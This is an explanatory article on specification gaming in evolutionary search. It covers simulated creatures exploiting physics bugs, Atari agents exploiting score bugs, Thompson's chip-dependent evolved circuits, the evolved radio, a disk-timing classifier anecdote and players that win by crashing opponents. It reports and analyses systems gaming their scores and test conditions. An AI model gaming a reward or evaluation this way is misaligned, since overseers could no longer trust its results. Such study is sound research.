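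A cell moving downwards at 1 metre per second sinks at most 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, but up to 10 millimetres in a step of a hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can supply 100 times the energy. The simulated cell gets this energy without doing the work a real object would have to do to press that far into the ground.

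Cheney's team raised the minimum size of the robots, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the time step was calculated. Without these changes, a physical copy of the vibrating robot would have performed far worse than the simulated one, an extreme case of the problem known as the reality gap. The team's original shortcut was reasonable for robots of a fixed size. It became exploitable because the search could change the number of cells, which affected how accurately the computer simulated each robot.

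During development of the video game *NERO*, released in 2005, players trained evolving robots to walk around walls, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

A model that is accurate for ordinary cases can also be wrong for extreme ones. William Punch worked with physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a football-shaped molecule. The fitness function was their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search found a very low-energy arrangement in which all the atoms sat at the same point.

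A crude formula shows how this can happen. Suppose it lowers the energy by 1 unit for every pair of atoms closer together than a certain distance. In a buckyball, 60 atoms with three neighbours each form 90 such pairs, so the energy falls by 90 units. With all 60 atoms at one point, all 1,770 possible pairs count, and the energy falls by 1,770 units. The physicists' model was surely better than this, but it also lacked a rule against putting two atoms in the same place.

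When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed it. The physicists patched the model to keep the atoms apart. The next search again found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Fixing the model might have taken many more rounds of searching and patching, because the physicists had tested it on arrangements that occur in nature, and the search could also try arrangements that don't.

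### Two ways to score at Q*bert

The flaw can also be in a finished commercial product. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games from screen images. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each generation, the strategy made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each, and built the next network from a weighted average of the best 50. Fitness was the game's own score.

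In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies, and completes a level by visiting them all. One evolved network collected some points and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the network could keep repeating the cycle.

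Another network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to almost a million before the time limit.

They trained three networks on Q*bert and tested each in 30 games with slightly different starts. The best network averaged 263,242 points, although the second trick failed in 22 of its 30 games. Scores near a million in the other eight are enough to produce that average. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Three networks trained with a rival evolution strategy averaged between 4,300 and 12,775.

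Chrabaszcz and colleagues call only the second trick a bug. The first follows the game's rules as written, so it is an exploit only if the experimenter wanted a network that completes levels. The second trick didn't always work, because it depended on events at the start of the game that the network couldn't control, but it scored so highly when it did work that the successes outweighed the failures.

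### Exploits as a way to find bugs

Lehman and colleagues call such results "unintended debugging" and argue that they can advance research by exposing simulator faults that would otherwise remain. The repairs to Sims's and Cheney's simulators support this argument. Sims described this as a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulator, but not necessarily the most practical.

Selection exposes only the bugs that raise a score. If an error makes every good gait fail, the search will move away from those gaits and nobody may notice. One bug can also hide another, because creatures that exploit the first can take over the population and leave few that exploit the second. The experimenter then has to fix the first bug and run the search again to find the other. Someone also has to recognise the exploit. A creature that shoots into the air is hard to miss, but one that gets 5% of its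 speed from an arithmetic error looks like a slightly better walker.

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by making failure the goal. To search for the overflow in the aircraft brake software, the tester could vary the aircraft's weight and speed and the pressure on the drums, and give the highest score to the case with the lowest calculated force under the hardest braking. Nigel Tracey and colleagues developed a general method of this kind, which searched for a permitted input that made a program violate a formal description of what it must do. The score measured how close each input came to causing a violation, so the search could make progress before it found a fault. When they tried a related technique on a real safety-critical system, it found inputs that triggered error conditions in the software.

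*Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) describes this work, several similar projects, and a tool of Feldt's own that evolves tests to reveal new behaviour in a program while a programmer is still writing it. The programmer decides whether each result is what the program should do, and these choices guide the search. In a case study, the tool found faults in both a program and its specification. According to Lehman and colleagues, the aircraft brake work led to Feldt's ideas about evolutionary testing, and others later recognised the papers on those ideas as important early contributions to search-based software engineering, which uses search algorithms to solve problems in software development.

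Feldt also used evolved programs to question the requirements. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) compared 400 evolved brake controllers on the same 10,000 landings. Many controllers failed in small clusters of landings near the specific weights and speeds at which the requirements limited the hook force. Feldt suggested asking the customer whether the limit should vary smoothly with weight and speed. Some controllers stopped heavy aircraft more reliably but were too rough on light ones, and others did the reverse, which suggested that two of the requirements conflicted. Feldt warned that these difficulties might be specific to evolved programs, and noted that the controllers had no memory they could use freely. The method also needs a simulator, which a project may not have early in development.

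None of the 400 controllers overloaded the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper one might be enough. But a simulator that turned very large forces into zero would also show no overloads. An engineer should check the force calculation before ordering the cheaper cable.

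## Why did evolved circuits depend on their chip and their surroundings?

A simulator contains only the physics somebody programmed into it, and evolved creatures and brake controllers have exploited mistakes in that programming. An experimenter can avoid such mistakes by building every candidate and testing it in the real world. Electronic circuits suit this approach because a computer can rewire some chips almost instantly. However, a real-world test setup also includes the temperature of the room and the equipment on the next bench.

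### A chip that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of a grid of small cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from, so loading a new string of bits turns the chip into a different circuit. Evolutionary search can treat the string as a genome and mutate it by flipping a few bits.

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, obtained a test version of the XC6216, an FPGA made by Xilinx. His experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, and could also pass signals straight through from one neighbour to another. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit, and there were about 10^542 possible strings. None of them could damage the chip, so the computer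 could load random ones without checking them.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, calls this approach "intrinsic" evolution, in which every circuit is scored by running it on a real chip. The difference from simulation matters because a logic gate is a small group of transistors. Designers treat its output as 0 or 1, but the voltage takes a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to change and passes through all the values in between. Conventional chips hide this behaviour with a clock, a regular pulse that gives every gate time to settle before the next step. Thompson supplied no clock and allowed any wiring, including loops that feed a gate's output back into its own input while that output is still changing.

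### Telling two tones apart

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made the task trivial by letting it count ticks between one wave and the next, and Thompson allowed no components outside the chip to help with the timing. Cells that react within 5 nanoseconds therefore had to tell apart waves that repeat every 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds, which many people thought was impossible.

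The computer started with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 by recombination and mutation, with an average of 2.7 flipped bits per string. To score a circuit, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in a random order that changed every time. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, produced one reading per burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

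| k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so a circuit could use either voltage for either tone. Before the main experiment, Thompson measured k₁ and k₂ as 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, so that a circuit that only connected its input to its output would score zero. Judging by these values, such a circuit gave readings about 0.7% higher for the slower tone, because of a quirk in the measuring equipment. When both constants were 1, the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

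In earlier experiments, Thompson recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and the search made no progress. Scoring circuits by their average output voltage instead rewarded very small improvements.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
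| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Thompson ran the search for about another thousand generations and saw no further change. At five seconds per test, testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes about 14 days, which fits the two to three weeks the experiment lasted.

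### What the circuit depended on

Thompson first traced the paths to the output and found that only about half the cells had one. A program then tried fixing each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1, and kept the change if the circuit still worked. The circuit worked with all but 32 cells fixed. Some cells with no path to the output still mattered. Fixing most of these had only a small effect. For example, fixing one in the top left corner caused occasional unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. But fixing another, at the bottom right, badly disrupted the circuit, although no neighbour used the result that the cell computed. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but didn't establish which.

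Temperature also mattered, because the circuit could measure time only by the speed of its own components. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31.2 °C it also handled tones not used during evolution, giving a steady high output above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each change shifted the frequency at which the circuit separated fast tones from slow ones. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone was no longer steady.

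To find out whether the circuit relied on one patch of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. This took about seven hours of testing, compared with two weeks for the original search.

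By 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had found that the circuit measures each pulse separately. Each pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one, and the output is correct within 0.2 microseconds of the pulse ending. Yet nothing in the circuit seemed to be counting. During a pulse its power consumption fell to the resting level, the internal signals they could monitor did not change, and a detector they built on the chip found no stray pulses going round the loops.

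They guessed that the chip stored the length of the pulse as charge. Any two conductors close together can hold a little charge, an effect called parasitic capacitance when it is unintended, and this charge might slowly build up or drain away while the input is high. They couldn't confirm this, and neither a computer simulation nor a copy of the circuit made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They could, however, explain the unconnected cells, which lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. In simulation, small changes to the delays on those paths had much the same effect as disabling the cells.

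A circuit full of feedback loops might run correctly for days and then start behaving differently, and no five-second test could rule this out. The analysis also showed that this circuit is very unlikely to drift slowly into failure, because its input forces all the loops into a fixed state every time it goes high.

### What popular accounts add

Many retellings of the experiment are more dramatic than the evidence. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says the circuit had 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson counted 32 working cells, and most of the unconnected ones had only minor effects. The figure of 37 may come from adding five to his count. The article also names magnetic flux as the most likely cause, a more specific explanation than Thompson's measurements support.

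The same article reports that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. This is true, but the evidence comes from the later analysis, in which the circuit performed worse on another chip. In the original experiment, Thompson moved the circuit only within one chip.

In some accounts, the circuit also recognises speech. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, Clive Davidson's 1997 New Scientist article, describes Thompson saying "go" and "stop" into a microphone while a line on a screen jumps up and down. Damn Interesting presents this as the result of running the tone experiment for a few hundred more generations. Thompson's paper covers only the two tones, so the speech demonstration is less well documented than the rest.

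### The oscillator that picked up a radio signal

Layzell next tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave without an input signal. Conventional designs set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. The tone circuit had kept time without capacitors, so Layzell wanted to see whether evolution could also produce an oscillator with a precise frequency without them.

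The apparatus was Layzell's "evolvable motherboard", a board of electronic switches that could connect its components in any combination. For this experiment the components were ten transistors, and the target was 25 kHz. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, gave the score as

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency. The constant k scales the second term, which is largest when f equals the target.

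Signals at or below 60 Hz earned only the term *a*. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz and leaks into nearby circuits, and Layzell didn't want circuits to earn points for passing it on. The term *a* rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to select.

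Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of 25 kHz. Some other circuits scored well but produced only a faint signal of 10 to 50 millivolts, and an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The 20 samples covered only two milliseconds, and the received signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

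A faint signal may have scored so well because frequency counted for far more than strength. The equipment converted 25 kHz to 3 volts, so a perfect frequency was worth 3 points if the score was in volts. If strength was also in volts, a steady received signal of 30 millivolts at the right frequency would score 3.03, and a genuine oscillator of 100 millivolts would score 3.10.

A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The aerial was the copper track on the circuit board, which the evolved circuit had connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed that the input was sensitive. When somebody held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high, but fell if the person was earthed. This is good evidence that the circuits responded to electric fields in the room. The evidence that the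 fields came from the computers is weaker, because Bird and Layzell don't report switching the computers off or shielding the board.

Some evolved circuits depended on nearby equipment or on the particular transistors they were built from. In early experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope that monitored them was plugged in. Layzell simulated one of these circuits with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked, which showed that the oscilloscope was acting as a component. In later experiments, some of the successful oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After the computer reloaded these circuits, they worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, perhaps because that order left charge in the right places. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency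 of a typical oscillator by up to 30%.

Retellings have also distorted the story of the radio. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) described a circuit that stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver, although it only amplified stray interference. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the work to Duke University, but Bird worked at Sussex and Layzell at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. A Duke website only hosts a copy of their paper.

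### Did these circuits cheat?

Thompson wanted evolution to use the physics of the chip. The paper opens by arguing that the point of working on real silicon is to let its physical behaviour "be used freely", without making it imitate a designer's model. Engineers prevent unplanned interactions between the parts of a circuit because they couldn't otherwise calculate what it would do, but this takes extra space and components. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) starts from the hypothesis that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution might find better ones among those they miss. On this view, an unconnected cell that improves the timing is a success of the method. The circuit worked over the whole temperature range in which it evolved, and Thompson thought no more could reasonably be expected.

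Bird and Layzell go further and treat the radio as a discovery. They compare it with a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution, where threads of metallic iron grew along the paths of strongest current and dissolved where the current stopped. He rewarded useful behaviour with extra current, which made the useful threads grow. In about half a day he trained a dish to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one, and he trained others to detect magnetism or acidity, though none had a built-in sensor. Bird and Layzell know of no devices besides Pask's and the radio that built a new sense organ in this way. They argue that a simulation practically can't build one, because its programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the device. Robot designers still work within that limit.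 According to *Metasensor* (2024), evolving a robot's sensors often means choosing and arranging ready-made ones from a library.

Engineers normally want a design that can be copied thousands of times, with every copy working in both hot and cold rooms. By that standard, a circuit that works only on one particular chip and in a narrow range of temperatures hasn't achieved the goal, because it relies on incidental features of the test. Thompson accepted this criticism and called over-adaptation to the exact test conditions the outstanding problem with unconstrained evolution.

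Which view is right depends on the circuit. The tone discriminator did what Thompson asked, so it is an exploit only if the goal was a design that would work on any XC6216, which the original search never tested. The radio is an exploit under either view, because Layzell asked for a circuit that generates a 25 kHz wave and the radio circuits only amplified a signal from their surroundings. The oscillators that depended on the soldering iron are harder to classify. They did generate the right frequency, but that dependence would make them impractical in a product.

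### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson's remedy was to vary the test conditions so that a quirk of one chip or temperature would no longer reliably raise the score. The 1997 paper proposes testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures by electric heat pumps and run at different supply voltages. The chips could run side by side, so the search would take no longer. The score would depend on performance under all the conditions, and the way the results are combined affects which circuits win. If they are simply averaged, a circuit that is perfect on nine chips and useless on the tenth beats one that reaches 85% on all ten.

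Thompson pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and named the apparatus the "Evolvatron". *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as an attempt to make the final circuits more robust, but doesn't report how far it succeeded. Thompson's transfer experiment is somewhat encouraging, since 100 generations were enough to adapt the tone circuit to new silicon. But readapting a circuit to a new place is easier than finding a single circuit that works everywhere.

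Xilinx then stopped making the chip. The XC6200 series was unusual because the company had published what each bit did. Later manufacturers kept this secret and encrypted the strings for cost and security reasons, so researchers could not evolve FPGA circuits at this level for nearly two decades. Whitley and colleagues resumed the work after hobbyists worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

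Supposedly identical chips differ measurably. A simple hand-designed oscillator, loaded onto four iCE40s in the same room, ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. When an oscillator evolved on one of the chips was loaded onto the other three, two produced no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude and then stopped its output, which returned to normal once the chip cooled.

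The scoring rule caused another flaw in the evolved oscillator. The score depended only on how close the number of pulses in one second came to the target, so the pulses didn't have to be evenly spaced. The best circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and in repeated measurements its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce regularity, but a longer count would also ignore the spacing between pulses. Layzell's ratio of lowest to highest frequency, or a penalty for uneven gaps, would address the problem directly.

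A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) replicated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40, evolving a new tone discriminator. The new setup could reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of previous approaches. Whitley's team had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate. They couldn't save time by dividing the candidates among several chips, because a circuit's score would then depend on which chip it was tested on. Thompson's plan avoids this problem by testing every candidate on every chip. Software for such experiments is now publicly available through projects such as *BitstreamEvolution*.

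Other researchers accept that every device is different and search for a new solution on each one. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, a team applied voltages to a random network of nanoparticles about 200 nanometres across, and used artificial evolution to adjust them until the network behaved as a chosen logic gate. According to RadioRadar's *Evolutionary approach to circuit design demonstrated*, this took less than an hour and could take advantage of defects in the material. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a similar approach for space missions, in which circuits would redesign themselves during the mission at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C, where components no longer behave as they do on Earth. For these uses, dependence on the device does no harm as long as the search can run again when the device changes.

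Most evolutionary design of electronics still happens in simulation. Whitley and colleagues attribute this to manufacturers' need for designs that work on every copy of a device. Even projects that aim to evolve controllers on working machines may begin in simulation. *Evolution at the Edge* (2025) presents a method for evolving small neural networks in real time to control a combustion engine. The paper demonstrates the real-time evolution in simulation, and the networks run on the physical engine had also learned in simulation.

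## Could an evolved program read the answer from disk layout, load timing or the operating system?

Evolved circuits picked up heat, stray charge and radio interference because they ran directly on physical components. Most evolved programs run on an ordinary computer, under an operating system that shares out the processor, memory and disks. The operating system and this hardware also affect how a program behaves, mainly by changing how long operations take. In the best-known report of a program exploiting such effects, an image classifier supposedly classified each picture by where its file was stored on a hard drive.

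### One comment, two short summaries

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna began in 2018, has a one-line entry called "Timing attack". In computer security, a timing attack discovers hidden information by measuring how long an operation takes. The entry describes a genetic algorithm for image classification that evolved such an attack and inferred the images' labels from their storage location. Its source is a comment that Adam Ierymenko, a software developer, posted in 2013 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

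Krakovna's list credits the example to Gwern Branwen, whose essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* has an equally short summary and links to the same comment, so the two entries count as one report. Neither gives the accuracy or the number of images, or explains how the programs loaded the files or how anyone found the cause. It is also unclear from them whether Ierymenko ran the experiment or heard about it from someone else. Krakovna checked whether submitted examples fitted the definition of specification gaming, but that doesn't show that they happened.

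One-line summaries can also be inaccurate. The same list describes the food-and-poison networks of Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune as classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous while ignoring the features of the "input images". In the account by Lehman and colleagues, the networks learned from reward and punishment which objects to eat. That account mentions a mushroom only as an example of a poisonous object and does not mention images. Readers can correct the list's entry using this account, which the experimenters helped to write, but the comment is the only source for the timing attack.

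### How a file's position could give away its label

It is physically possible for load timing to reveal the answer. Suppose someone saves 100 pictures of cats and then 100 pictures of dogs to a hard drive. Operating systems often place files close together when they are saved in sequence, so the cat pictures end up in one area of the disk and the dog pictures in another. The drive reads data with a head on a moving arm. If the test setup records every score in a log file stored near the cat pictures, the arm starts each new load from there and has to travel farther to reach a dog picture, which therefore takes longer to load.

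Say that cats take 8 milliseconds to load on average and dogs take 12, and that the times in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 milliseconds. A program answers "cat" if the load took less than 10 milliseconds and "dog" otherwise. The threshold is 2 milliseconds from each average, or 1.33 standard deviations, so the program's accuracy is

Φ(2 / 1.5) = Φ(1.33) ≈ 91%,

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given number of standard deviations. The program reaches this score without reading a single pixel.

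If the experimenter shuffles the files across the two areas, half the cats load quickly and half slowly. The program gets 91% of the cats that load quickly right and 9% of those that load slowly, which averages 50%. It also averages 50% on the dogs.

A real drive might be noisier than this. Many drives turn 7,200 times a minute, or once every 8.3 milliseconds, and the head may wait up to a full turn for the right data to pass under it. If this wait were the only source of variation, load times would have a standard deviation of 2.4 milliseconds, and the same threshold would be right 74% of the time. That is still far better than guessing, so selection would favour a program that used the threshold.

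An ordinary held-out test might not reveal the trick. If the experimenter sets aside every fifth picture from each folder, those pictures are still in the same two areas of the disk, so the program scores as well on them as on the rest.

A more serious difficulty is that operating systems keep recently read files in memory. An evolutionary search tests its candidates on the same pictures repeatedly, and 200 pictures of 100 kilobytes each take up only 20 megabytes. After the first few tests, the pictures would probably all load from memory in a small fraction of a millisecond, wherever they were on the disk. The exploit would work only if the collection were too large for the available memory or the test setup read from the disk every time. Position also matters much less on a solid-state drive, which has no arm to move.

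### How time gets into a program

Load time can't affect the answer of a program that starts running only after the picture is in memory. The program would have to load the picture itself or be running while something else loads it.

The most direct way for a program to get the answer is to read a clock before and after the load, subtract one reading from the other and compare the result with a threshold. These steps might be hard to evolve if none raised the score without the others. The task is easier if the clock restarts at zero for every test, because the program then needs only one reading after the load and one comparison.

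Programs can also measure time without a clock if they can run two threads, which are sequences of instructions that the computer executes side by side. One thread loads the picture while the other repeatedly adds 1 to a counter. At 100 million additions a second, the counter reaches about 800,000 while a typical cat picture loads and 1.2 million while a typical dog picture loads. Without a counter, one thread could set the answer to "cat", do about 10 milliseconds of pointless work and then change the answer to "dog", while the other thread loads the picture and then submits the current answer.

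A program with no clock or threads can still exploit load timing if the test setup has a time limit. Suppose the setup stops every program after 10 milliseconds and treats a missing answer as 0, which happens to be the code for "dog". A program that loads the picture and then always answers "cat" will finish in time for most cat pictures and run out of time for most dog pictures. It scores 91%, although its code contains no comparisons. If the setup marked missing answers as wrong, the same program would get most of the cats right and none of the dogs, for a score of about 45%.

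A limit on processor time wouldn't stop the slow loads, because waiting for a disk takes real time but hardly any processor time. Some evolved repairs to faulty software got around such a limit by sleeping, which let them run forever.

An experimenter can close some of these routes by choosing the language the programs evolve in. In *Image classification by evolving bytecode*, Pike (2025) evolved image classifiers as code for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer and executes only the instructions its designer provided. If those instructions don't include clock access, file access or threads, no mutation can add them. A time limit enforced outside the virtual machine could still let timing affect the score.

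There is some evidence that evolution can work with small differences in time. In *Fine-Grained Timing Using Genetic Programming* (2010), David White and colleagues tried to control how long evolved programs took to run. They produced programs with unusual timing properties, and had more success with the overall statistics of the running times than with the exact time for each input. However, they rewarded timing on purpose, and the programs controlled their own running time. The classifier in the disk story would have had to respond to how long something else took, which is a different ability.

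### Could the scheduler leak answers too?

The operating system's scheduler decides which program runs on which part of the processor, and for how long. A program could infer a label from it if the computer were busier during tests of one class than of the other. Suppose a laboratory tests all the cats before midnight and all the dogs after it, when a backup starts. A program that timed one of its own loops would find it slower for dogs. Neither Lehman and colleagues' collection nor *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an evolved program that read its answers from the scheduler.

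Running speed varies on shared machines. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) reports a peak of 1.1 trillion operations a second from a single run, and a median of 0.65 trillion. The experiments used 16 of the machine's 48 threads, and a wide mix of other people's jobs used the remaining 32. The operating system could also slow down individual processor cores. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the peak and the median can't be attributed to scheduling alone.

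Variation like this usually gives an exploit nothing to work with, because other people's jobs slow down cats and dogs equally often.

A learning program can use changes in speed when they correlate with the right answers. *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story* (2024) looks back on research by Jack Cook, Jules Drean and their colleagues into an attack that identifies which website someone is opening. The attacker runs a program on the same computer, records how the program's speed varies, and trains a neural network to match these records to websites. Cook's team traced most of the information to interrupts, the moments when the operating system pauses a program to deal with something else, such as arriving network data. Earlier researchers had believed the information came from the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share, but the attack still worked after the team removed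 the cache accesses.

The research shows that an operating system's activity can reveal what another program is doing, although nobody evolved that network and the attackers chose to record timing. It also shows that people can easily misidentify why a classifier succeeds, even when they are studying it closely. Someone could make the same mistake in the disk story, since a program that exploits load time may not be exploiting position on the disk.

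### What would confirm the disk story

File size is an alternative. If the dog pictures are more detailed and compress less well, their files are larger. At 100 megabytes a second, an extra 400 kilobytes takes 4 milliseconds to read, which accounts for the whole gap in the example. A program could also use the order of the tests. If the experimenter always tested the folders one after the other, a program that counted to 100 before switching from "cat" to "dog" would get every answer right.

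An experimenter who still had the evolved program could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| What the program relies on | Shuffle positions on the disk | Make all files the same size | Shuffle the test order | Replace the pixels with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, through load time | Score falls | No change | No change | No change |
| File size, through load time | No change | Score falls | No change | No change |
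| Order of the tests | No change | No change | Score falls | No change |
| The pictures themselves | No change | No change | No change | Score falls |

Each change must affect only one factor. Copying the pictures into a new folder, for instance, might alter both their positions on the disk and the order in which the software lists them. The noise pictures must be the same size as the originals and occupy the same places.

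Adding a delay would test the timing explanation. If the experimenter makes every cat take 4 milliseconds longer to load, the program should start labeling 91% of the cats as dogs. Two hundred pictures would be enough, because a guesser gets about 100 right, give or take 7, while the timing program gets about 182.

Reading the evolved code would also show whether the program had any way to measure time. Without the code or a record of such tests, the disk story is a plausible anecdote, no better supported than Danny Hillis's recollection of creatures that exploited a rounding error.

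### Answers in the order of the data

Data order gives a program a much easier shortcut than disk timing, and it is well documented, while the disk story has no comparable evidence. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their networks came to rely on the alternation of food and poison. The researchers found the cause by analysing the networks and removed it by randomising the order.

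A test set grouped by class is as easy to exploit as one that alternates between classes. With 100 cats followed by 100 dogs, a program that receives feedback can answer "cat" until its first mistake and "dog" from then on, getting 199 of the 200 answers right.

Order can also be a legitimate part of a solution, as in Hodjat's multiplexer rules, which relied on the order of evaluation, not on the order of the test cases. A small invented multiplexer shows how this saves rules. It has two data inputs, A and B, and a switch. The output should equal A when the switch is 0 and B when the switch is 1. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, two rules are enough:

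1. If the switch is 1, output B.
2. Output A.

The second rule, "output A", doesn't mention the switch because the software reaches it only when the switch is 0. In the reverse order, it would always apply first, and the output would be right for six of the eight possible inputs. A reader who ignored the order might conclude that the rules couldn't work.

Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a platform that spreads evolutionary search across many computers. Checking the rules on every possible input gave stronger evidence than a held-out test would, because it left no case untested. The evaluation order was also a stable part of the rule language, whereas the alternation of food and poison was an accident of one experiment.

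### Winning by crashing the game

Some evolved game players benefited from the computer's limits without reading any information from it. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network based on a system for playing Othello.

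The network had to name a square on a board without edges, so its designer used output units with an exponential activation function, which can produce very large numbers. If such a unit computes eˣ, an input of 9 gives about 8,100 and an input of 14 gives 1.2 million. The evolved network won many games by immediately moving to a very distant square. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and so forfeited the match.

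A program that uses one byte per square can fit a board of about 8,000 by 8,000 squares into 64 megabytes. A board of 1.2 million by 1.2 million squares needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any student's computer had in 1997. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have needed a few bytes for the distant move.

Whether this was cheating depends on the purpose of the tournament. *Specification Gaming Examples* calls the moves invalid, and Lehman and colleagues call them non-existent, but an infinite board contains every square, however far away. The moves seem to have been legal, and the opponents' programs were faulty. Still, the class presumably wanted to know which program played best, and a distant opening move is no help against an opponent that doesn't crash. Miikkulainen co-wrote the collection that includes this story, but it gives no figures for how often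 the trick worked.

Christoph Salge and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their 2008 paper, *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*. According to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the search was more likely to delete players that lost, so several players evolved ways to crash the game. If the search deleted every loser, a player that won 40% of its games would survive 40% of the time, while a player that crashed every game before the end would always survive.

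The two cases need different scoring rules. In Salge's experiment, a crash apparently prevented a loss from counting, so counting an unfinished game as a loss for both sides would have removed the advantage. In the tournament, a crash already counted as a loss, but for the wrong program. The experimenter has to decide which program caused the crash, and in the tournament the faulty code belonged to the victim.

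### How far to trust the stories

Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts because stories passed on by word of mouth tend to pick up errors. Everyone who co-wrote a selected submission became an author of the paper, so the people who were there put their names to the published versions. Signed first-hand accounts can still contain faulty memories, as the confusion over whether Feldt's aircraft brake was on a ship or a runway suggests, but they are much less likely to be invented outright.

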